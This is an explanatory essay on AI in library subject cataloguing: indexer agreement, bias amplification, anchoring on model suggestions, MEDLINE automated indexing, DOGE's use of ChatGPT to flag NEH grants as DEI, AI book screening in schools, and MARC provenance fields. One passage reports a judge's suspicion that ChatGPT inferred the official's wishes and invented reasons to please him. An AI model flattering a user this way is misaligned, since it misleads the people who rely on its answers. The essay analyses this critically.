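In Tang's comparison, Columbia, Harvard and Princeton shared a main topic for 93.3% of works but had identical headings for only 39.4%. Tang also counted each pairing of a heading with a book, and 35.6% of the pairings came from only one library, so a reader could not find the book under that exact heading in the other two catalogs. Tang cites older studies in which indexers typically agreed on only 10% to 50% of exact terms.

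A common measure of such agreement is the Jaccard index, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets:

Jaccard index = headings in both sets / different headings in the two sets together

For example, *Leave the Judgment to Me* lists both the nine headings that Laura Daniels chose for Tomas Cole's *Possessed Landscapes* and the six that a browser extension suggested. None of them match exactly, so the index is 0/15, or 0. If we keep only the part of each heading before the first dash, Daniels's headings reduce to five main topics and the extension's to six. The two lists share one topic, if we count "Indigenous people" in the extension's list as a match for "Indigenous peoples". That makes ten different topics in total, so the index is 1/10, or 0.1.

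For each book, Tang divides the number of headings that all three libraries used by the number that at least one of them used. The median was 0.50 for exact headings and 0.86 for main topics. A book with a score of 0.50 might have two headings that all three libraries used and two more that only one or two of them used.

Copied records explain little of this agreement. All three libraries shared at least one heading for 76.9% of the works with records from three different agencies, compared with 81.4% of the rest. (Tang labels these figures as agreement on main topics, but they average out to the overall rate for exact headings, 80.7%.) The check is incomplete because a record shows which agency cataloged the book but not what the cataloger consulted first. Daniels, for example, often checks how others have used a heading when the subject is unfamiliar.

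Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the headings were fair. In 2015, three careful catalogers given the same book on undocumented immigrants would probably all have chosen "Illegal aliens", because LCSH required it. Three catalogers today would all leave "White flight" off Kevin Kruse's book because LCSH has no such heading. Columbia, Harvard and Princeton all follow LCSH, so their headings will agree even where LCSH is biased.

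### How a majority grows

Amplification means that a label's share moves further from its starting point as a system labels more items. Suppose catalogers have chosen between two headings for books on redlining, "Discrimination in mortgage loans" (term A) and "Discrimination in financial services" (term B). They have used A on 600 of 1,000 old records and B on the other 400. Suppose also that the descriptions of the next 1,000 books don't indicate which term fits better.

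A system that always picks the more likely term will give term A to all 1,000 new books, raising its share from 60% to 80% (1,600 of 2,000 records). If a later system learns from those records and labels another 1,000 books in the same way, the share reaches about 87%. Term B no longer appears in new records, although nobody decided that it was the worse choice.

A system that samples in proportion would instead give A to about 600 of each new thousand, chosen at random, and the share would stay near 60%. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) draw the same contrast in *Data Feedback Loops*, using photographs of women in health care. Two thirds are labeled "nurse" and one third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures shows which label is right. A program that picks the more likely label would label every new photograph "nurse", while one that samples would keep the original proportions.

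Ordinary accuracy tests favor a system that always chooses the more common heading. If catalogers kept dividing books on redlining 60–40 between headings A and B, a system that always chose A would match them 60% of the time. A system that sampled in those proportions would match them only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A library that bought the higher-scoring system would therefore get the one that amplifies the catalogers' preference for A. But sampling would scatter similar books between the two headings by chance. Where A and B mean different things, it would be better to give the system a scope note and enough of the book to apply it.

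New human labels limit the drift. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, under certain assumptions, total amplification can never exceed

(m + k) / m × δ

where people label m new items in each round, the model labels k, and δ is the most that a newly trained model departs from the shares in its training data. If δ is two percentage points and people label half of the new items, the share can never move more than four points, however many rounds there are. If people label only a tenth, the limit is twenty points. For a system that turns a 60–40 split into 100–0, δ is at least forty points, and the limit offers no protection.

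Models do not always amplify bias. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, gender bias grew considerably when a model labeled people's roles in photographs, but bias stayed stable in a simpler image-labeling task. Some models that choose the likelier label still roughly reproduce each label's share of the original data. But the proof assumes that people keep labeling as they did before the model arrived, and there is good reason to doubt that catalogers would.

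### Copied records and anchored catalogers

If a hundred libraries import the same model-written record, a developer who trains the next model on their catalogs without removing duplicates will count one labeling choice a hundred times.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, with 410 online workers. In the main experiment, groups of five labeled each of 200 quotations from community conversations about health and vaccines, using a list of 20 themes. Some saw only the quotation, while others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40% without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions.

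The suggestions also changed what the collection seemed to contain. "Basing decisions on data", as a motive for getting vaccinated, went from 4 quotations to 19, moving from the rarest personal motive to one of the most common. The workers were no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the answer key, GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels had not changed. A library that tested a model against records its catalogers had made with that model's help would inflate the model's score in the same way.

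Online workers with no stake in the result may be unusually easy to influence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found that people relied too much on automated advice and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the few other studies that did this found much weaker effects.

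AI suggestions can sway experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned correct judgments at a rate of about 7%. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, but all relied on it more when short of time. The effect of time pressure is probably the most relevant finding for libraries with large backlogs.

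No published experiment appears to have tested catalogers for anchoring. The closest evidence comes from the National Library of Medicine, where a program gave indexers suggestions for two decades. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that indexers there used 70% to 80% of the program's top ten suggestions. Less experienced indexers appeared to rely on it heavily, while some experienced ones ignored it. High use doesn't prove anchoring, since many of the suggestions were presumably good. Daniels suspects that starting from the extension's list would have led to a narrower search and more superficial headings. This is one cataloger's guess, but it is consistent with the experiments.

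The design of the software matters too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewing AI suggestions while labeling were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort. In cataloging, accepting a heading can take one click, while replacing it means searching LCSH for a better one. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labeling project, avoided anchoring by showing people the model's answers only after they had recorded their own. Daniels worked in the same order on Cole's book. This order preserves a second opinion but loses most of the time the suggestions were supposed to save.

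### Many libraries, similar models

When one model labels everything, it can repeat the same labeling pattern across a million books, with no other cataloger's habits to offset it. Libraries already rely heavily on one another's records, but a copied record spreads one cataloger's decision about one book, and another cataloger with different habits will have handled the next.

Suppose a book has a secondary topic, such as women in Napoleon's time, and each cataloger has a 50% chance of giving the topic a heading. If three libraries catalog the book independently, the chance that at least one includes the topic is 87.5%. If all three take their headings from one system that also has a 50% chance of including it, the chance is only 50%. The average catalog is as likely as before to include the topic, but a reader who searches all three no longer benefits from three separate judgments.

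Researchers call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formally arguing in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off, because everyone makes the same mistakes. Buying from different companies may help libraries less than they expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them, so better models won't necessarily restore variety.

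A library can't rely on a majority vote among models either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but the others outvoted it too often.

Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, almost everyone would have got at least one. But random ranking is a low baseline for exclusion, because the firms were filling the same job and some applicants may have been unsuited to it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that a single algorithm makes such exclusion more likely.

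Models don't always agree, either. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models agreed with one another much less than human coders did about features of rituals, such as whether people sang in time together. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 models disagreed most about the texts that also divided people. A library could therefore run several models and send the books they disagree about to a cataloger. This would catch many close calls but miss any bias the models share.

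Agencies' use of the same model would also weaken the evidence about human agreement. If two agencies had accepted its suggestions for a book, LCSHBench would still count their records as independent opinions.

### MEDLINE as a test case

One system labels nearly everything in MEDLINE, the National Library of Medicine's database of medical research articles. Since 2022 a program has done the first indexing of every article, using terms from the library's own vocabulary, MeSH, and people have reviewed only part of its work. Giustini and colleagues report that most articles now get their terms within one business day. Human indexing used to take two to three months and cost about $10 an article, according to *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025). The library also had well over a million new records a year to index,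 so it had good reasons to automate.

*The Check Tag Cliff* (2025) found that the label "female", which marks studies that included women or girls, fell from 30% of records for papers published in 2019 to 10% for those published in 2023. Research on women can't have declined that quickly, and two other databases showed very different patterns. The likely cause is that the indexing program worked from titles and abstracts, while articles often give the sex of participants only in the methods section, which human indexers could read. Individual indexers sometimes forget labels, but the program missed the same information every time. Anyone who used the label to find studies of women would have missed many of them.

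Amar-Zifkin and colleagues examined 711 records from early 2023 and found that 43% lacked a term for a significant concept. They didn't compare these records with human indexing, so the figure doesn't show that people would have done better.

MeSH has had the term "Intersex Persons" since 2020, but *Invisible in the Index* (Philippopoulos, 2025) reports that only 13 articles carried it by January 2025. The automatic indexing program had indexed none of them. Philippopoulos found about a hundred automatically indexed articles that should have had the term. The omission began with human indexers, who had missed the term in other articles, so a system that learns from their work has few examples of it.

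In 2024 the library replaced the program with a neural network. For *Still a filtering failure?*, Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2026) checked 2,285 records indexed by the network that a standard search filter excludes as animal studies, and found that 1.1% were studies of humans. The rate had been 4.2% for the old program and 2.2% for human indexers. So a single system can label more accurately than people, at least when the label is common and factual and people had applied it consistently. Askin and colleagues note that the network does less well on terms that human indexers used inconsistently. Those are also the terms most likely to involve a value judgment.

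The new program doesn't repair the old records. The library has considered using it to update some of them, but that would change the results of searches that researchers have already published. Some of the old errors have probably spread to Embase, another large medical database, which reuses MeSH terms for part of its contents.

### Uniform words and uniform judgments

A librarian could fairly reply that the whole purpose of a controlled vocabulary is to make headings uniform. Chan objects to chatbots that bypass the rules because those rules bring everything on a subject together under one heading. On this view, many of the headings that only one library used are defects, and a system that removed them would be working as it should.

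The reply is right about wording. Nobody benefits when one library writes "Social aspects" and another "Sociological aspects" for the same thing. Uniform wording is also easy to revise, because one change to the vocabulary can update every record.

But much of the disagreement remains when the subdivisions are removed and only the main topics are compared. The share of works with identical sets rises from 39.4% to just 49.8%, so five out of six works whose headings differed still differ. Tang attributes most disagreement to how specific the headings are, which fits the fact that the libraries nearly always share at least one topic. Specificity can affect the main topic too, so some of the remaining differences may be two ways of expressing the same idea. Others are decisions about which further topics deserve a heading, and Tang's figures don't separate the two.

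*Possessed Landscapes* illustrates the difference between using uniform names and assigning headings uniformly. Using one name for the country throughout a catalog would help readers, but giving the book a heading for the Salween Peace Park in every catalog would help only if Daniels was wrong to reject that heading. LCSH can determine the form of the park's name but not whether this book should have it as a heading. If one model makes that decision for every library, the decision will look like a consensus, and no one will be able to find a mistake in it by checking the vocabulary.

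A single system could still give different libraries different headings. Birger Hjørland acknowledged that indexing for a particular public costs more, and a model could reduce that extra cost. The feminist library in his Napoleon example could ask for authorized headings about women's lives and add them to the shared record, while a military library could ask for headings about campaigns. Each library would still have to decide what its readers need and check that the book provides it.

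## When nobody defines the category: canceled grants and removed books

In the spring of 2025, an official reviewing US government grants asked ChatGPT whether each one related to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) but did not define the term. The answers helped to decide which grants the government canceled. Some schools have used AI in a similar way to choose library books for removal. People lost funding or access to books because of these labels, which is more serious than the delay a poor subject heading usually causes a reader.

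### How the grants got their labels

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museum exhibits and public programs. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants for DEI and "environmental justice" as far as the law allowed. In a second order, he told them to stop funding "gender ideology". NEH staff then reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one low, medium, high or not applicable.

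Grant recipients and scholarly associations later sued. The fullest account is federal judge Colleen McMahon's decision, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), filed by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and the other plaintiffs, shows that the agency asked its staff whether grants *promoted* DEI or the other banned causes. Even so, the staff gave a high rating on that question to a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the Midwest because it discussed racial discrimination and the taking of land. The confusion between studying a subject and promoting a cause therefore began before anyone used AI.

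On March 12, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, met the agency's leaders. Neither had experience awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". ACLS points out that the list did not include "white", "heterosexual" or "Caucasian". Half a century earlier, Marshall had objected that LCSH labeled minorities but not the majority. Fox's search looked for such labels, so grants without them were less likely to be flagged.

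Fox then gave ChatGPT the description of each of the 1,162 grants that the staff had rated not applicable and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" and including an explanation. Fox testified that he did not define DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. His own definition, which he left out of the prompt, covered any grant about a particular minority group, whether the group was defined by ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion.

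The omission mattered because "DEI" can mean an employer's hiring policy, a training course, a belief that institutions should include people they once shut out, or any study of such people. In a controlled vocabulary, a scope note would specify which of these the term covers.

The words "at all" in Fox's question made matters worse by setting the threshold at nearly zero. A grant could meet it with one sentence about reaching a wider audience, whereas under the Library of Congress's 20% rule, a topic mentioned only in passing doesn't get a heading.

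ChatGPT also had little information about the projects. Cavanaugh confirmed that he and Fox relied on the short descriptions in the agency's spreadsheet and did not read the applications or look at the projects' websites. Such descriptions state a project's subject, but often not its argument.

### What ChatGPT answered

Some of the answers would be wrong under almost any definition. A whaling museum applied for money for a pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton and described the visitor experience as "inclusive." ChatGPT said this matched DEI principles. It also answered yes for a new edition of the laws of ancient Rome, and for the digitization of Boston Pops concerts recorded between 1958 and 1979, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion, a standard that nearly every grant the agency makes would meet.

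Other answers are harder to call mistakes. ChatGPT answered yes for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, because the event had affected Black civil rights. When a lawyer asked Fox about the label, he agreed with it because the film was "focused on a singular race". He also agreed with the label on a documentary about Jewish women forced into slave labor during the Holocaust. Both labels were correct under Fox's private definition but would be wrong under one limited to hiring policies and training courses.

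McMahon compares two grants for programs about veterans. One would have funded discussions of the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT answered yes because the project aimed to "uplift and recognize" their contributions. The other was for readings of war literature, offered to veterans and serving members of the military and, in separate forums, to the West Texas community. ChatGPT answered no, explaining that the project "focuses on veterans". The judge concluded that the difference was race. The two descriptions also differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the group's name, but ChatGPT's explanations support the conclusion.

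McMahon also suspects that ChatGPT inferred what Fox wanted and invented reasons to please him. That is possible, since chatbots tend to go along with their users. But the prompt did not mention canceling anything, and most of the answers can be explained without this theory, because a program that applies "at all" literally can connect almost any humanities project to inclusion.

The court's opinion gives 1,057 as the number of grants identified as related to DEI, but this is not ChatGPT's total. ACLS explains that Fox reached the figure by adding ChatGPT's answers to the grants that NEH staff had already flagged, all of which he marked "Yes", even those the staff had rated "low". Neither source gives the number that came from ChatGPT alone. ACLS does report that about 400 grants were flagged by neither the staff nor ChatGPT. If all of those were among the 1,162 that Fox submitted, ChatGPT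 answered "Yes" for about 760, or roughly two in three.

### From label to cancellation

Fox put the results into a spreadsheet with a column headed "DEI Rationale". For grants that the staff had flagged, the column contained only a statement that the agency had identified DEI involvement. For the rest, it contained ChatGPT's explanation word for word. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, received the spreadsheet without knowing that a chatbot had written any of it.

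McDonald saw that some of the explanations made no sense. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for canceling a grant when the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but that the decision was Fox's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the advice. McDonald later testified that the explanation for a grant to digitize historical books with paper flaps that readers can lift mischaracterized the project.

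A "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. Fox and Cavanaugh also reviewed the roughly 400 Biden-era grants it had not flagged, and ACLS says they presumed these were wasteful unless they fit the new administration's priorities. About 1,477 grants went on the cancellation lists and only about 40 survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and of Albert Einstein.

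Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could be kept, so the 40 survivors should all have come from the unflagged group. If so, about one in ten grants marked "No" survived, and none of the flagged grants did. At that rate, only a little over a hundred of the 1,162 grants would have survived even if ChatGPT had answered "No" to all of them. ChatGPT mainly supplied a written reason for canceling hundreds of grants that the agency's own staff had found no reason to question.

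The recipients never saw those reasons. Fox sent the notices over McDonald's name, and they mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. They said the agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. Someone restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany could not point out that the house had nothing to do with DEI, because nobody had told them DEI was the reason. Even the court had trouble finding out. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned keywords or AI. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to add what was missing.

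### The ruling of May 7, 2026

McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful for three reasons. The government violated the First Amendment by punishing grant recipients for views it thought their projects expressed. It violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to end. And DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the agency's grants.

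The government argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT, and that Fox had used the tool only to bring out the context of each description. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and copied the answers into its lists. The government could not name one grant for which Fox had read ChatGPT's explanation, disagreed with it and let the grant continue. McMahon compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the software.

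This seems right, and it would be right even if ChatGPT had been much better at the task. An official who hires a contractor to draw up a list and then acts on it without checking is responsible for the list. Otherwise, any agency could avoid responsibility for a decision by delegating it to a chatbot.

The government had a stronger argument about priorities. Voters had elected a new president, and a government does not have to pay for every kind of scholarship. McMahon accepts that a new administration may favor different projects in future, within the law. But these grants had already been awarded, and the law that created the agency directs it to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including the culture of "a minority, inner city, rural, or tribal community". Some of these subjects counted against a grant in Fox's review.

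The government also said that the recipients could not sue as a group, because a court would have to check whether the DEI label fitted each grant. McMahon answered that it made no difference whether the label fitted. Many of the labels were plainly wrong, but officials had canceled the grants because of the labels, right or wrong. More accurate labels would therefore not have been a defense. The Colfax Massacre film, for example, was about violence against Black people, and canceling its grant for that reason was part of what made the process illegal.

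The ruling does not forbid agencies to use AI to sort grants, and most of its reasoning would apply equally to an official who did the same by hand with a keyword list. It orders the government to withdraw the cancellation notices but does not require it to pay the money immediately. The government appealed on July 6, 2026. ACLS told recipients to keep applying to have their grants reinstated, because the government still had to comply during the appeal.

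### Screening school libraries

School officials in Mason City, Iowa, had a better-defined question in 2023. A new state law barred school libraries from holding books that described or depicted a sex act, a term Iowa law already defined. Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent, had far too many books to read in the few weeks before term started. She began with books often challenged elsewhere, excluded those challenged for reasons other than sex, and asked ChatGPT whether each remaining book contained a description or depiction of a sex act. The district removed 19 books, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

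Exman argued that the tool had kept more books on the shelves. This is plausible, because a nervous district with no time to read could have removed every title on the lists of challenged books, and in Mason City a book did stay because ChatGPT answered "No". But nobody can know what the district would have done without the tool. The method also left the first selection to people who had complained about books elsewhere, so a novel with the same kind of scene but no complaints against it would never have been checked.

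ChatGPT had only the titles, so it relied on what it had learned about the books in training. When the magazine *Popular Science* asked it whether the same 19 books contained "explicit or sexual scenes", it flagged only four. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a book can describe a sex act briefly without being explicit. But the law applied to descriptions of sex acts, and a district that had used the magazine's wording instead might have kept most of the 19.

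Districts in Texas have used AI to screen library books since 2025, when the state passed a law against "indecent" and "profane" material in school libraries. The law defines indecent content, but the definition depends on whether the content is "patently offensive". Two parents who had read the same book could easily disagree about that, so the definition doesn't settle which books a model should flag. In England, Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, has reported on a list of 193 books at a school in Greater Manchester, about ten times as many as Mason City removed.

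Campaign groups were scoring books before schools had chatbots. BookLooks, an American website that closed in 2025, rated books from 0 to 5 and published the passages it objected to, along with a count of the swear words. Anyone can repeat a count and get the same result. But a count doesn't distinguish a racial slur in a novel about segregation from one in a racist pamphlet, just as Fox's search for "tribal" didn't distinguish one project about Native Americans from another. Models may also have been trained on these reports. If so, a school that gives a model only a book's title could get back a campaign group's opinion without knowing where it came from.

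The American Library Association demonstrated in October 2026 that reversing the prompt brings out a book's merits instead of its faults. The favorable answer isn't necessarily more accurate than the hostile one, because each prompt directs the model to only half of the evidence. A school that wants to judge a book as a whole has to ask for both halves and then decide how much each should count, which a prompt can't do for it.

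### What a better model would fix

A current model would probably avoid the silliest labels, such as DEI for metalwork or Roman law, and make fewer factual errors about what happens in well-known novels. The version of ChatGPT that Fox used had trouble even with simple instructions. According to ACLS, the prompt prohibited the phrase "this description" and set a limit of 120 characters, but ChatGPT's explanation for a history of plastics in American cities begins with those words and runs well past the limit.

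Giving a model too little text is also fairly easy to fix, if someone decides to, because models can now read a full grant application or a whole novel quickly and cheaply. The full text would help most in a case like Mason City's, where the answer is in the book and a model could quote the passage for a librarian to check. It might have made things worse for the grants, because a forty-page application contains many more passing mentions of diversity than a short description does. Each mention would be enough for a "yes" when the question is whether a grant relates to diversity "at all".

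The leading question is a different kind of problem, because a model that follows instructions well will follow that one too. Some models might report no connection despite the wording, or point out that almost everything is connected to DEI in some way. But Fox set the threshold, and a model that followed instructions more closely would apply it more consistently. Asking whether DEI was a grant's main purpose would have produced a very different list.

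The yes-or-no format hid how weak many of the connections were. The NEH staff had four ratings, and Fox turned three of them into "Yes". ChatGPT had only two options, with no way to indicate that the answer depended on the definition or that the description was too short to tell. A better model may well be able to identify uncertain cases, but it can't flag them if the form has no option for that. Adding "unclear" would be easy, but it would help only if somebody then reviewed those cases.

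However capable a model is, if it is asked about DEI without a definition, it has to pick a meaning. A very capable model would pick a sensible one and apply it evenly to all 1,162 grants. The result would look more convincing than what Fox got and be harder to challenge, but nobody could be asked to defend the choice of meaning. If Fox had written his own definition into the prompt, a perfect model would have avoided the mistakes about whales and concerts that made the process look absurd, but it would have flagged the Colfax Massacre film, the Holocaust documentary and every other project about a minority group. At least the definition would have been in writing, and a lawyer at the agency could have objected to it before the notices went out.

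McDonald's review failed for reasons unrelated to the software. He read some of the explanations, saw that they were wrong and said so. But he didn't know where they had come from, he had only days to respond, and the people who had produced the list were free to ignore him. A reviewer needs enough time and information to find a mistake and the authority to stop decisions based on it. The grant recipients knew their own projects and could have caught many of the errors if the notices had included the label and the reason for it.

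## Showing readers that a label is a judgment

Library records have codes for who or what supplied a heading, so they can show where a label came from, unlike the notices that canceled the humanities grants. A catalog can also show readers a second heading or explain a disputed one.

### Codes in the record

Libraries store and exchange records in a format called MARC, which gives each kind of information a numbered field. Topical headings go in field 650, along with a digit or short code for the vocabulary they came from. Field 040 has codes for the agencies that created or changed the record.

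Field 040 doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the headings. If a library uses a model to write a record, the field contains the library's code. OCLC's *2025 AskQC office hour member Q&A* (2025) explains that AI is a tool organizations use and has no code of its own. Under RDA, the main rules for describing library materials, an agent must also be capable of "being held accountable for its actions", so OCLC advises against naming AI as the author of metadata. This rightly places responsibility on whoever uses the tool, as Judge McMahon's ruling on the grants did, but it gives other libraries no way to identify the headings a model chose.

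Field 883 does. The German National Library, the Library of Congress and OCLC proposed it, according to the Library of Congress' *Data Provenance in the MARC 21 Bibliographic Format* (2012), a decade before ChatGPT. One of the field's official examples, slightly shortened here, concerns a book on antique bottles. Without the mark, the heading looks like this:

```
650 #7 $a ANTIQUES & COLLECTIBLES $x Bottles $2 bisacsh
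```

With the mark, it looks like this:

```
650 #7 $8 2\p $a ANTIQUES & COLLECTIBLES $x Bottles $2 bisacsh
883 0# $8 2\p $d 20120206 $q OCoLC $c 0.85
```

The first version shows only that the heading comes from BISAC, the book trade's list. In the second, the matching codes after $8 link the two fields. The 0 at the start of field 883 means that the heading is fully machine-generated (1 would mean partly, and 2 not at all). OCLC ran the program on February 6, 2012, and gave the result a confidence of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

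Other examples in the Library of Congress' *883* (2020) include a program's version number and an expiry date. Norway's national library made one machine-generated Dewey number valid from the start of 2012 to the end of 2014. Both details could help with disputed headings. If a library discovered that one version of a model had been leaving out Indigenous knowledge, it could find all the headings from that version. An expiry date would be a reminder to check whether a term was still acceptable.

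The confidence value is easy to misread. Bryant and Dortmund (2025) report in *Striking the right balance* that metadata managers from OCLC's partner libraries found AI confidence scores unreliable. Even a reliable score might only predict which heading catalogers would choose, not whether that heading is appropriate. In 2015, for example, a program could have been correctly certain that catalogers would choose "Illegal aliens".

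### What happens to the mark after review

OCLC's *Special Cataloging Guidelines* recommend a simpler approach for WorldCat. If AI wrote an entire record and no cataloger has checked it against the item, the library adding it should code it as preliminary and include a note in field 588, such as "Record generated by AI on May 21, 2024". If AI only added to an existing record, the note can be as vague as "Some metadata was created with AI assistance", with a date. OCLC chose field 588 because catalogers already use it and it is meant for public display, while field 883 might not work in every local system. But a reader who sees the vaguer note can't tell whether AI supplied the headings or just the table of contents.

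OCLC strongly recommends marking unreviewed AI output but doesn't require it, and it will not keep AI-generated metadata out of WorldCat. Nobody seems to know how much is there. On August 12, 2025, OCLC staff told members they were not aware of any AI-generated records in WorldCat. Nine days later, they said they had not tried to count them, and that the wording of the notes varied too much for a complete list.

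The guidelines allow a cataloger to delete the note after checking the record with the item in hand. If the check happens before the record reaches WorldCat, the library leaves the note out. James (2025), in *Striking the right balance*, a presentation for OCLC, similarly recommends recording provenance for unreviewed output and updating it as needed. There is a good case for dropping the note after review, because the cataloger has taken responsibility for the headings, and nobody records which colleague or reference book suggested a heading that a person assigned.

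However, anchoring may lead a cataloger to approve a model's headings when they would have chosen others on their own, and once the note is gone, nobody can go back and compare. A library could delete the public note after review but keep field 883, with a 1 for "partially machine-generated". Readers would no longer see a warning about unchecked work, but researchers could still find out what the model had influenced.

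Libraries also set their own rules. *Cataloguing with AI in Alma* (2025) says that Alma, a library system with a built-in AI assistant, records AI use in field 588 and in a provenance code on individual fields. Staff can search for the records the assistant has worked on. Harvard's draft guide, *Alma AI metadata assistant*, says the library adds a code to keep such records out of WorldCat until a cataloger has reviewed them. The records still appear in Harvard's public catalog unless someone suppresses them, so readers may see them before they are reviewed. American University Library has a stricter public policy for its digital collections, which requires human review of every title, description and subject.

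Marking only the machine's headings could also mislead readers by making the unmarked ones look like plain fact. People created "Illegal aliens" and assigned it to thousands of books. Since 2020, field 883 has also had a code for headings that no machine helped produce, so a library could record the origin of both kinds. But neither code would show that anyone had objected to the term.

### What readers see on screen

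Most readers never look at MARC codes, so some libraries change the heading that readers see. Helen Kim of the Getty Research Institute compiled an informal list of these efforts, with entries as late as April 2021. Deschutes Public Library changed terms related to "Illegal aliens" and 185 others. The State University of New York replaced "Illegal aliens" in records it had imported directly but not in a separate index made up mostly of articles, so one search could return both wordings.

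Dartmouth kept both the official heading and a local one in its records but hid the official one from readers. This spared them the insult, but a student who saw only the local heading would have had no reason to suspect that the Library of Congress used another, or that Dartmouth students had campaigned against it. The student also would not have known to search for the official heading at another library, where it might have been the only one that worked.

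Yale's staff later recognized that displaying both headings was not ideal, because readers still saw the offensive term. But readers who see two names for one group at least get a hint that somebody had to choose.

Parallel headings from a second vocabulary can do this more systematically. In another official example for field 883, the Yiddish writer Isaac Leib Peretz has a second heading, "Perec, Icchok Leib", from the German national list. A code identifies the list, and field 883 shows that a program added the heading. The two lists also give different birth years for him, "1851 or 1852" in one and 1852 in the other.

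A library can add LGBTQ+ headings from the Homosaurus in the same way. That would help readers who dislike LCSH's "Sexual minorities", as many of Lake and Nicholson's respondents did, while others could still search for that heading. (The Chicago History Museum chose to replace some LCSH headings with Homosaurus terms instead.) But unless the catalog also displays the names of the two vocabularies, readers will see only a longer list of similar phrases. Somebody also has to keep up with changes to both vocabularies.

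A general notice that a catalog contains outdated or offensive language is the easiest form of disclosure. It can cover millions of records at once, but it doesn't identify a heading or explain what is wrong with it. Someone who reaches a record through a web search may never see the notice. Harvard tried a more specific notice, a banner that appeared when a reader searched for "Illegal aliens". The banner didn't reach readers who first saw the phrase on a book's record.

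### DE-BIAS: an explanation beside the term

DE-BIAS, an EU-funded project, puts an explanation next to the disputed word. It was built for descriptions of objects in museums, archives and libraries, where offensive terms can appear in titles and free text as well as in headings. *Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project made a list of contentious terms and a program to find them.

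The list has 687 terms: 220 in English, 163 in German, 161 in Dutch, 75 in French and 68 in Italian. Most concern ethnic and religious identity, gender and sexuality, or migration and the colonial past. Each entry explains what is wrong with the term and how to handle it, in language a younger secondary school pupil could follow. The editors drew on more than 170 sources and 12 sessions with over 60 members and allies of the affected communities. Jewish participants discussed German terms, for example, and LGBTQIA+ participants discussed English and Italian ones. The participants searched real collections, argued about what they found and came back to revise the explanations.

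The editors treated each language separately because an insult in one may not be an insult in another. "Queer" is on the English list because it was once a slur, but not on the Italian one, because Italian borrowed the word after English speakers had reclaimed it.

Many participants wanted the project to explain offensive terms rather than mask or replace them. They thought keeping the terms preserved the historical record, acknowledged past discrimination and recognized the people who had resisted it. This argument is strongest for historical text. If a photographer's original caption contains a slur, a museum that rewrites it removes evidence of how the photographer saw the people in the picture. The argument is weaker for a subject heading, which the library writes itself to help today's readers. A library can replace the heading and keep the old term as a cross-reference.

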